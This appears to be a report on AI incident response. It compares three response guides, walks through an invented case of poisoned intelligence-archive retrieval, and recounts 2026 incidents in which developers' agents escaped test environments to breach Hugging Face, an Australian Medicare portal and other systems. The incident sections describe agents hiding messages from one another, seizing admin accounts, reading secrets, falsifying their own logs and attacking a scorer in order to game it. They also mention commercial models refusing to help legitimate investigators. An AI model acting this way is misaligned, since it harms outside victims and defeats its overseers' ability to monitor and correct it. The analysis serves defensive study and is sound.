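In-Q-Tel's 2024 guidebook mainly recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, according to the summary in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026). The plan sets out what to do with the system during the weeks it can take to understand why it failed.

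This reverses a common habit in software maintenance, where engineers find the bug before deciding what to do. Microsoft gives similar advice, because investigators may never isolate a single defect. Some organisations already separate investigation from containment. *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, a 2026 classification of responses to real incidents, lists the two separately. In one of its examples, Microsoft revoked an access token and investigated the potential impact after its AI researchers accidentally exposed internal data.

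In-Q-Tel's definition of an AI incident covers undesirable or unexpected behaviour that causes "immediate or potential harm to people or property", whether or not anyone intended it. The word "potential" includes near-misses, which NIST's working definition of an AI-induced incident excludes. Brennen also lists nine topics for a response policy, including who makes decisions during an incident, how to reproduce it, how to keep a chain of custody for the affected systems and data, and when to watch an attacker or intervene. This last choice is especially important for an intelligence agency.

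The case for planning around malfunctions rests partly on a 2021 analysis by In-Q-Tel and the law firm BNH.AI of 169 incidents from 1988 to 2021. According to Brennen, 95% of them were unintentional and involved no attacker. If the same were true today, CoSAI's six sample playbooks would be of little use in most incidents.

That figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast. The incidents came from public media, and journalists are more likely to hear about a biased hiring tool than about a poisoned military model. Victims of a successful attack may not know about it, and those who do have reasons to keep quiet. The sample also ends before chatbots and agents came into wide use. In addition, a spy agency attracts more capable attackers than most organisations. Still, the count is a good reason to write a plan that works before anyone knows whether an attacker is involved.

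### What incident records leave out

Better records would make such counts more reliable. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) presented a study that compared records of AI incidents with those in aviation and cybersecurity. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute conducted the study with funding from the Department of War. The study found that AI records often lack information about the system involved and rely on second-hand accounts, according to NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the programme of the May workshop. An engineer who reads that "an algorithm" misidentified someone learns little about how to prevent the next mistake.

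In aviation, Turri notes, reports cover the whole journey from loading to disembarkation, and staff can report in confidence. The study's proposals for AI are:

- a mandatory repository under federal oversight, with first-hand reports that officials can investigate;
- a channel that removes identifying details, so that engineers can describe failures without fear of reprisal;
- a database of AI systems that officials compile before anything goes wrong and then link to incident reports.

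The database would be particularly useful because it could show what had changed before a failure, such as an update to the data or the model. But the first two proposals are in tension, because investigators need precise technical details, which in a small programme could identify the engineer who supplied them. Intelligence agencies would also need a classified version of the database, since a public list of their systems would help their adversaries. The October 2024 White House framework required agencies to keep an inventory of high-impact uses, which could have been a starting point.

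### An example: false reports in an intelligence archive

An invented case shows what the guides would mean in practice. An intelligence agency has an assistant that searches an archive of 200,000 reports before answering a question. In this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds the reports closest in meaning to the question and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer.

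A foreign intelligence service wants to hide a submarine under repair. It plants 12 false reports through two news suppliers that the agency pays. The reports state that the dry dock is closed.

**Preparation.** For each answer, the agency logs the time, the analyst, the question, the answer, the model version and the reports the assistant retrieved. These logs need as much protection as the archive, because they reveal what the agency wants to know. The agency also copies the archive every night and keeps each copy for 90 days.

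The containment plan allows a duty officer to block any supplier's reports or switch the assistant off. The officer can act immediately, and a senior official reviews the decision within four hours. If the assistant is off, analysts use an ordinary keyword search, which they practise every quarter.

**Detection and analysis.** One Monday, the assistant tells an analyst that the dock is closed, but a new satellite image shows cranes working there. The log shows that the answer relied on three reports from the first supplier, the oldest of which arrived 11 days earlier. The agency also updated the model the previous week. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, published in August 2026, describes a similar problem that could plausibly have been caused by a corrupted document, prompt injection, poisoned training data or a model update.

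The team uses a separate copy of the system to ask the question 20 times with the three reports available and 20 times without them. The assistant answers that the dock is closed in 18 of the runs with the reports and in one of the runs without them. The reports are therefore the main cause, and the update probably isn't. The test takes a few minutes and shows the team what to isolate, but it can't show whether someone planted the reports or the supplier made an honest mistake. Finding that out could take weeks.

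**Evidence.** Investigators first collect whatever will disappear soonest. This principle is called the order of volatility, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* applies it to AI. In this case, investigators start with open conversations and the assistant's temporary memory, then save the search results, the index and the archive, and finally the model's version, instructions and settings. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends saving the retrieved material and the memory, and keeping logs in a form that reveals tampering.

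If a company hosts the model, the agency must ask it to keep its logs and the exact model version in use. This is best arranged in advance. According to NIST, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued at the May workshop that investigations of AI agents fail without a "reproducibility envelope" from before the incident. In this case, that means enough saved material to ask the model the same question under the same conditions.

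**Containment.** Copying everything takes two hours, and other analysts could receive the same false answer in that time. The duty officer therefore hides the first supplier's reports from the assistant immediately. The reports aren't deleted, so the evidence is preserved and the officer can restore access if hiding them turns out to be a mistake.

The supplier sent 10 of the 12 false reports, so this works for most of them. The other two arrived 40 days ago from the second supplier, and the team doesn't know about them yet. Switching to the archive copy from 12 days ago would not have removed them either. The analysts would also have lost about 3,600 genuine reports, assuming 300 arrive each day.

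That afternoon, the team searches for every report on the dock and finds the other two. Since there could be more elsewhere, the duty officer switches the assistant off for the naval analysts, who return to keyword search. They work more slowly but can see where each report came from. Everyone else keeps the assistant, with both suppliers hidden.

**Eradication.** The team moves the 12 reports to a sealed store, rebuilds the index and clears saved conversations that repeat the claim. It then finds from the logs that the assistant relied on the false reports in 46 answers to 19 analysts, who used those answers in five finished intelligence reports. The agency corrects all five. Without logs of which reports the assistant retrieved, it would have had to review every recent report on the subject.

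**Recovery.** Before returning the assistant to the naval analysts, the team asks the 46 questions again, ten times each, and checks that none of the 460 answers repeats the claim without a genuine source.

This test is necessary but would miss some attacks. CoSAI describes AgentPoison, a method researchers developed for planting records that an agent retrieves when a question contains a particular phrase. In their experiments, the agent retrieved the planted records at least 82% of the time when the phrase was present, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by no more than 1%. The team therefore also checks that every document in the archive came from a known source through an approved route.

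Finally, the team tests a new filter for incoming reports with 50 harmless fakes, and the filter catches 47. If each of an attacker's fakes had the same 6% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 12 would have about a 52% chance of getting at least one into the archive. The agency adds a rule that the assistant must show its sources and warn the analyst when an answer depends on a single supplier.

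**Post-incident activity.** The team turns the 46 questions into a test that it runs after each update, as *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* suggests. It also records the incident first-hand, including the design of the search system, the kind of detail Turri found missing elsewhere.

### Where the three guides differ

All three guides would support most of these steps. They differ mainly on who decides and what happens in the first hour:

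| | CoSAI | AI Safety Institute | Brennen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An incident commander, who consults the legal team | Eventually, an automated judge | Someone the agency names in its policy |
| First step | Copy evidence, then quarantine the data source | Isolate the smallest affected part or switch to a backup | Follow the system's containment plan |
| While the cause is unknown | Investigate, then restore service in stages | Keep unaffected parts running | Stay on the plan, for weeks if necessary |
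| Main danger in this case | Analysts receive false answers during the copying | The backup also contains false reports | The plan may not anticipate false reports |

In-Q-Tel's approach is the best starting point for this agency because the duty officer can act without a diagnosis. The plan also needs the fine-grained controls that the AI Safety Institute recommends, because an officer who could only switch the whole assistant on or off might hesitate to shut it down over three suspicious reports. CoSAI is most useful after the first hour, when the team needs to preserve evidence and decide whether it is safe to restore the service.

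The choice between watching and intervening could change the order of the agency's response. The agency could protect its analysts immediately by hiding the foreign service's reports, because the service can't see the agency's assistant and won't notice. It could delay complaining to the supplier, which the service might notice, while the agency studied what else the adversary wanted it to believe. CoSAI's playbooks have no step for this decision, which companies would seldom need to make.

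### Authority to switch a system off

Of everything in this example, real organisations are most likely to lack the duty officer's permission. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, describes current response practices as "fragmented and sometimes improvised". It argues that an effective response depends on clear authority to take disruptive action, such as disabling an application or pausing a model's training. The experts ranked response frameworks third among their priorities for cost-effectiveness, but outside the top ten for importance.

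Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services. That is a reason for caution about some of their recommendations, but an organization can decide who may switch off a system without buying anything.

The criticism is only partly fair to the three guides. CoSAI names the person accountable for taking a model offline, and Brennen tells organisations to name a decision-maker. But neither specifies what that person may do without asking someone else, and a duty to consult lawyers could cause a long delay at night. A usable rule would specify which steps the officer may take alone, for how long, and who takes over when the officer is unavailable. The organisation should also accept some false alarms, because an officer who expects to be punished for one will probably wait for more evidence.

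The criticism is stronger when several organisations run parts of the same system. The agency in the example controls its own archive, so the duty officer can hide reports. If a faulty model update had caused the problem, the agency might have needed the vendor to restore the earlier version. Gekker and colleagues want playbooks to specify how model developers, platform providers and customers hand work to one another. CoSAI mostly leaves these handoffs to contracts.

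Agencies should specify in the contract who can order a return to an earlier model, how quickly the vendor must comply and how long it must keep the old version. For military systems, the contract should also name an official whom the vendor can reach at any hour, because under NSPM-11 the vendor can't switch off a faulty model on its own.

### When shutting down causes harm

A power company may not be able to run without an AI system that helps balance the grid, whereas an intelligence agency can work without its assistant for a few weeks. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 226 sources on advanced AI in critical infrastructure for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and found that general principles such as "human oversight" often don't become procedures. Operators still need procedures for saving evidence, isolating a model and returning to an earlier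 version while the service keeps running.

One of their examples closely resembles the planted reports. A grid operator uses an AI assistant that searches manuals, maintenance records and supplier notices. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired, rushed operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which strains neighbouring systems and makes the fault harder to contain.

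Thapa and colleagues propose judging a response by the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to effective containment. Many researchers concentrate on detection, which may be a small part of that time. If it takes 5 minutes to detect a fault, 15 to confirm it, 20 to reach a manager, 30 to get approval, 5 to act and 10 to check the result, the total is 85 minutes. Detecting the fault twice as fast would save 2.5 minutes, while approving the action in advance would save the 50 minutes spent reaching a manager and getting approval.

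But acting quickly does harm if the approved step is wrong. Disconnecting the grid assistant is safe only if the operators can do its work by hand, and they may lose that skill if the assistant is always available. Isolating one data source is less disruptive, but other systems may depend on it. According to NIST, Saul described the same difficulty at the May workshop as a choice between stopping an agent mid-task, restoring an older model and isolating a document store that other systems still use.

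The AI Safety Institute takes this problem the most seriously, since avoiding unnecessary shutdowns is one of its main aims. But its method requires an accurate map of how a system's parts depend on one another, and Thapa and colleagues found that operators often have limited access to information about vendor-controlled components. CoSAI tells responders to consider the effect on the business and to activate alternative systems, but none of its six playbooks includes a step for doing so.

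In their critique, Thapa and colleagues offer criteria for judging a response but no procedure for carrying one out. They warn that there is little evidence on how AI failures spread between infrastructure systems. Their review covers the field in general and doesn't test any of the three guides in a control room.

In-Q-Tel's containment plan could fill much of this gap if operators made it specific to each system. A power company could measure how long its staff can balance the grid by hand, rehearse the handover and write the limit into the plan. If staff could manage for only six hours and finding the cause of a failure might take weeks, the company would need a backup system with a different model and different data. It would have to buy and test the backup before relying on the first system.

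## The 2026 breaches by AI developers' own agents

Between April and July 2026, AI agents that developers were training or testing got into other organisations' computer systems, which the developers had not intended. The two best documented cases involve OpenAI. In one, its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In the other, an agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

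| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first? | Hugging Face; OpenAI connected its own agents to the breach a week after it ended | OpenAI, in a review of old runs up to eight weeks later |
| How long did containment take? | About four and a half days, and the victim did it | Nobody intervened, and the portal's flaw was still open in September |
| When did government hear? | From Hugging Face, by 16 July; the date of any notice from OpenAI is unclear | From OpenAI, 83 days after the breach |
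| What did the public learn? | A great deal, from both companies and outside investigators | The sequence of delays, after a senator asked for the correspondence |

### The Hugging Face breach

The agents came from OpenAI's test of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never planned to release. OpenAI wanted to measure how well they could exploit security flaws, so it had switched off safeguards that would normally stop them. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, but the dates of the intrusion itself come from Hugging Face's timeline, as reported in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

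| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in OpenAI's training runs start leaving notes for one another in an internal software store. An internal team notices this, along with some forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity. On-call staff trace it to the security test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the software store. They take it offline, revoke credentials and start a rebuild. |
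| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests. |
| 9–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their network access on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that unidentified AI agents have attacked it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected any of OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacts the company. |
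| 21 July | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explained that the company uses AI to sort through security alerts, and that several signals together had exposed the intrusion. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response somewhat.

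Its responders then asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. With it they analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the days this would normally have taken. An agency that plans to use AI in its investigations should test a model it can run itself on real attack logs beforehand. National security agencies have a further reason to run their own model, because they could not send such logs to an outside company.

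Rob Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem with other security specialists, explains in a post for the training company SANS that Hugging Face recovered by rebuilding about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had left scraps of test code everywhere, and responders could not tell them from real malware. In such cases, Lee recommends rebuilding rather than trying to reconstruct what happened from evidence that the attacker may have partly made up.

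OpenAI's own containment was slower than it needed to be. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents inside OpenAI's network read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. Stopping a test does little harm and is easy to reverse, so the case for stopping first and investigating afterwards is strong, though it is much weaker for a power grid.

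Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it blocked the test entirely, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version still running. A developer cannot be sure that it has switched a model off without a complete list of the model's copies.

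It is less clear what OpenAI told the government. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by the time of its announcement. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI did not notice the attack until after the FBI knew about it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had disclosed the attack to federal authorities. Rozen reported for Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed by 23 July. On the same day, two members of Congress introduced a bill that cited the breach, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

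### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had 22 days between the alert of 27 June and the end of the test. On-call staff determined in June that the suspicious activity came from OpenAI's own test, which seems to have reassured them. They would hardly have let the same activity continue if they had traced it to an outsider. The Pentagon's AI security guide does not cover this kind of mistake.

The response on 5 July was better but still failed. Responders took most of the steps in a conventional procedure: they isolated the affected system, preserved its storage, revoked credentials, blocked the weakness and told the vendor. OpenAI then restarted its tests, and by the next day agents had reached the internet by another route. Responders to an ordinary intrusion would also remove the attacker, but OpenAI put its agents, the attackers in this case, back to work on similar tasks.

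Fixing more flaws would not have changed how the models behaved, either. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents in training for using methods it never intended. Eradication probably meant withdrawing or retraining the models, which the responders on 5 July had no obvious reason to consider. OpenAI acknowledges that its incident response leaders did not yet know about the agents' message board or see why it mattered, although an internal team had watched an agent use it in May.

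OpenAI concluded that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It is adding to its existing response plan a protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. The protocol will set severity levels that trigger escalation, name the teams that must take part, and specify who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve its return. This should reduce the confusion over who knew what. Whether it would have changed the decision of 27 June depends on the severity levels, which OpenAI was still developing in August.

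OpenAI's main defence is that the test was unlike normal use of its models. When it repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. When staff ran the company's automatic reviewer on records of the incident, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is good news for ChatGPT's customers, but OpenAI could presumably have used a reviewer during the original test too, because one that only raises an alarm does not stop a model from showing what it can do.

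### OpenAI's account and its critics

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI later said that the alert of 19 July concerned activity inside its own network and came six days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion. Many readers of the first statement would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists the company's late discovery among the main findings of the August report.

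The two companies also differed in how soon they published details. Hugging Face released a technical timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI added a short update the next day. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts the two releases. Hugging Face's chief executive called for "radical transparency" (IT Pro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August. It is candid about the missed warnings, though Forlini notes that it omits the instructions staff gave the agents.

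On the same day, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published a 91-page investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators report that they spent six days at OpenAI's offices and that OpenAI withheld nothing important to their conclusions except what they mark in the text. They identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

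OpenAI says the agents were looking for the test's solutions. The investigators say the agents could already produce the answers by cheating, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. If so, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the reason for the attack. The agents also put a lot of work into altering the records of their own actions. Responders therefore cannot assume that an agent's logs are accurate, and should keep a copy where the agent cannot reach it.

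This review was more independent than most companies allow, but OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7–13 July. That excluded the decision of 27 June and everything OpenAI did after the alert of 19 July, so the public still depends largely on the company's own report to learn how it handled the incident. One of the investigators called the breach "a major warning shot" in a post written in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

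### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal of another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or other personal information.

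The government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address for public reports of security flaws. Staff found the email about 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

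| Delay | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 days | Better monitoring at OpenAI |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days | A deadline for telling victims |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | An agreed contact, on duty at all hours |

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The middle delay is the hardest to excuse, because OpenAI knew that its agent had entered a government system, yet for at least four weeks it left the agency with a flaw that anyone else might have found. OpenAI had already been through the Hugging Face incident by then, so it can't have thought such events were trivial.

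OpenAI's email was part of the problem. It said that one of the company's models had got into the server, but it presented this as a security vulnerability and was sent to the inbox for vulnerabilities. Services Australia therefore spent the first days checking whether the flaw was real. A message to a named official that began with the intrusion would probably have been escalated much faster. The agency can fairly be criticised too, since nobody opened the email for a day and a half even though it came from one of the world's best-known AI companies.

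Albanese's department, PM&C, reviewed the episode with several agencies, including Services Australia, which was thus helping to judge its own conduct. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* covers the government's escalation and information sharing as well as the duties of AI companies. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. One is that it "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", in the wording of Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The Express Tribune's headline, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), overstates this recommendation. The review creates no duty and sets no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) makes clear.

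Ministers also plan a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and are weighing a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents. Legislation could come in 2027. A reporting deadline would mostly affect the 29 days after discovery, because such deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident. It would not shorten the 54 days before discovery, and a company that looks less carefully will have less to report. Australia would therefore need to require monitoring as well.

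### Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Anthropic's Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations, in incidents involving production data, malicious software that a model uploaded publicly, and a company's internal network. The incidents dated from April, according to McCann's *OpenAI, Now Anthropic* (2026). GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that neither Anthropic nor any of the victims noticed them at the time.

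Anthropic deserves some credit for looking and for publishing the results nine days after OpenAI's announcement. But it did no better than OpenAI had with Medicare on the first two questions in the table. Detection took about three months, and by then there was nothing left to contain.

In early August, Meta became the third major developer to disclose such a case, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Staff had told a model to hack an invented company inside a test environment, but it broke into a real company whose website used the same name. As far as the model could tell, it was attacking the target it had been given, so this looks more like an accident with a dangerous tool than an agent exceeding its instructions. The guidance three US agencies issued in October mainly covers the second kind of case.

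The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta and Anthropic had used the same contractor, Irregular, which had wrongly left the models with internet access. Irregular says it has fixed the problem and is writing new standards for safe testing. If either customer had noticed the problem, a warning from it could have led the other to check its tests, which is a good argument for the kind of information sharing that CISA's playbook encourages.

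### How many events nobody noticed

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). At least one came out involuntarily, when outside researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made to a German-language coding wiki from mid-May onwards. OpenAI had known for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company said it kept quiet because the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared". OpenAI then accepted that it needed standards for when to disclose such incidents.

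An incident's similarity to others is a poor reason not to disclose it. The wiki's owners needed to know regardless of what had happened elsewhere, and regulators can use reports of repeated cases to judge how common a problem is. In September, researchers also reported that OpenAI's agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*), though reaching a website does not necessarily mean breaking into it.

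METR has counted 44 incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count includes breaches and cases where agents faked results or acted against their users' intentions. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

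These figures count only known events. There does not seem to be a published estimate of how many others went unnoticed, but there are good reasons to expect some. The victims in Anthropic's three cases were unaware of the breaches, and Services Australia learned of its breach only because OpenAI searched old records and wrote to it.

Anthropic's review found about one affected run in 23,500. Extrapolating from this rate, which would give more than 42,000 affected runs per billion, is nearly useless. Anthropic counted only security tests with a possible route to the internet, and a contractor's mistake led to the incidents. Most of the billions of runs OpenAI reviewed were probably very different. The rate also excludes anything Anthropic's review missed.

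A better method would compare two separate searches, as biologists do when they estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose a company finds 20 events in its logs, outside researchers find 10 by searching the internet for traces, and 5 events are on both lists. The company has found half of the researchers' events. If it also found half of all events, the total is about 40, and 15 of them are on neither list. The true figure would probably be higher, because conspicuous events are more likely to turn up in both searches. Researchers would need each company's full list to make this estimate, including the cases it considers too similar to other cases to publish.

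## The October 2026 federal practices for agents that act without instruction

On 16 October 2026, after a summer in which several developers' agents broke into other organisations' systems, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such events. CISA produced it with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and NIST's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as the government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments in which companies test their models.

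The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that they focus particularly on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, which fits the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face breach. The practices "may also apply" to organisations that only deploy such agents.

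The NSA (2026) went further in its own announcement, encouraging every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices and calling them particularly crucial for people who protect national security systems and defence contractors. Organisations in national security would have to adapt the practices. An intelligence agency that rents an agent can limit its access and rehearse its response to incidents, but it can't retrain the model and may be unable to tell the public what the agent was doing.

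### Control incidents and near-misses

An event is a control incident, officially an "SI control incident", if it meets all of these conditions:

- One or more AI agents take significant actions.
- Neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agents to take those actions.
- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to define the task's scope or to ensure human oversight. These limits can be explicit or implicit.

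A control incident can occur during development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect an outsider. This makes it easier to act early than under NIST's definition of an AI-induced incident, which requires harm. OpenAI's agents probably caused a control incident when they took control of an internal software store before 5 July, and it would still have been one if they had gone no further.

A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, a filter might block an agent that tries to reach a forbidden website. The agencies include near-misses because these events can reveal weak controls.

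"Reasonably foreseeable" may be too broad, because it could cover a vast number of minor events. An agent that gives up after one blocked request is much less worrying than one that tries forty ways around the filter. A company with millions of test runs could record both kinds of behavior automatically but have people examine only the persistent attempts.

NIST, NSA and CISA also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. The Hugging Face breach was both, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery without permission can cause a control incident even if nobody has broken into anything.

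This distinction would have helped OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June, when they traced an alert to the company's own test and let the test continue. Under the agencies' definition, once they found that the activity was internal, they should have asked whether anyone had told the agents to do it.

### Instructed and uninstructed actions

The agencies treat an action as instructed if it results from an adversary's prompt injection or from a backdoor that someone deliberately put in the model. An agent that forwards secret files because of hidden text in an email is therefore outside the definition. This exclusion is reasonable because the operator is dealing with an attacker, and existing cybersecurity guidance already covers attackers.

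In a footnote, the agencies add that they would not treat such an action as the "primary cause" of a control incident, which leaves some room for mixed cases. For example, hidden text might tell an agent to forward one folder, and the agent, finding the folder locked, might steal an administrator's password to open it. Because the attacker did not ask for the theft, an operator could reasonably record it as a control incident that began with an attack. The answer would be less clear if the attacker had written "use any means necessary".

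Agents can also instruct one another, and those that attacked Hugging Face had exchanged messages. If agents that followed another agent's suggestion counted as "instructed", most of the attack could fall outside the definition. The definition refers to "one or more" agents, so it makes more sense to treat the whole group as the source and ask whether a person directed it.

A case Meta disclosed in August is harder to classify. A model broke into a real company that had the same name as an invented practice target. Meta's staff had told the model to attack a company with that name, but nobody had told it to attack a real business, so whether it acted without instruction depends on how one describes the action.

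The reference to implicit limits favours counting this as a control incident, since the staff obviously meant the attack to stay inside the test. The contractor's error in leaving internet access open doesn't rule this out, because the agencies say a control incident could involve an agent exploiting a misconfiguration that a person introduced by mistake. However, an action can break an implicit limit even if the operator directed it.

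If Meta decided that this was not a control incident, it could still record a near-miss, because a model with hacking tools and unintended internet access clearly posed a foreseeable risk of one. But it would be strange to call an actual break-in a near-miss, and the victim would have a cybersecurity incident either way. It would be better to report what happened to the victim and argue about the label later.

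A similar gap arises when the operator and the user are different people, because the agencies define agents, control incidents and near-misses, but not "operator". If an employee asks an agent to get around the employer's restrictions, the employee may be neither the operator nor an adversary. In that case, the agent's action would count as uninstructed even though the employee asked for it.

The NSA's announcement uses a looser definition, under which agents take significant actions "with real-world impacts" that are outside the user's intent. This gives different answers in several cases:

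| Event | Joint definition | NSA's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes an agent leak files | Not a control incident | Control incident, on a literal reading |
| An agent told to hack a practice target attacks a real one | Arguable | Control incident |
| Agents take over a developer's internal software store | Control incident | Only if internal effects count as "real-world" |
| A filter stops an agent from reaching a forbidden site | Probably a near-miss | Not a control incident |

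The joint definition should take precedence because it is in the guidance itself. But a defence contractor that read only the announcement might report prompt injections as control incidents and ignore internal ones. The NSA's emphasis on intent works better for the practice-target case because it doesn't depend on how literally the model followed its instructions.

### The ten practices

The agencies built the practices on the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 and NIST's current response guide. They cite elements of the framework beside individual recommendations. The table pairs each practice with the part of the framework on the same subject.

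| Stage | Practice | Part of the framework | What differs from an ordinary intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Protect, Identify | The organisation guards against its own agent |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Identify, Respond | Staff rehearse for an event that they may have started |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Detect | The activity may come from an authorised test |
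| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Identify, Protect | The agent may interfere with the monitor |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Respond (analysis) | The operator holds the agent's instructions and records |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Respond (mitigation) | The operator can stop the source directly |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Recover | Resuming means restarting the source of the incident |
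| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Respond and Recover (communication) | The operator may know before the victim does |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Respond (communication) | The organisation reports harm that its own system caused |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Recover (communication) | Other developers may be running similar agents |

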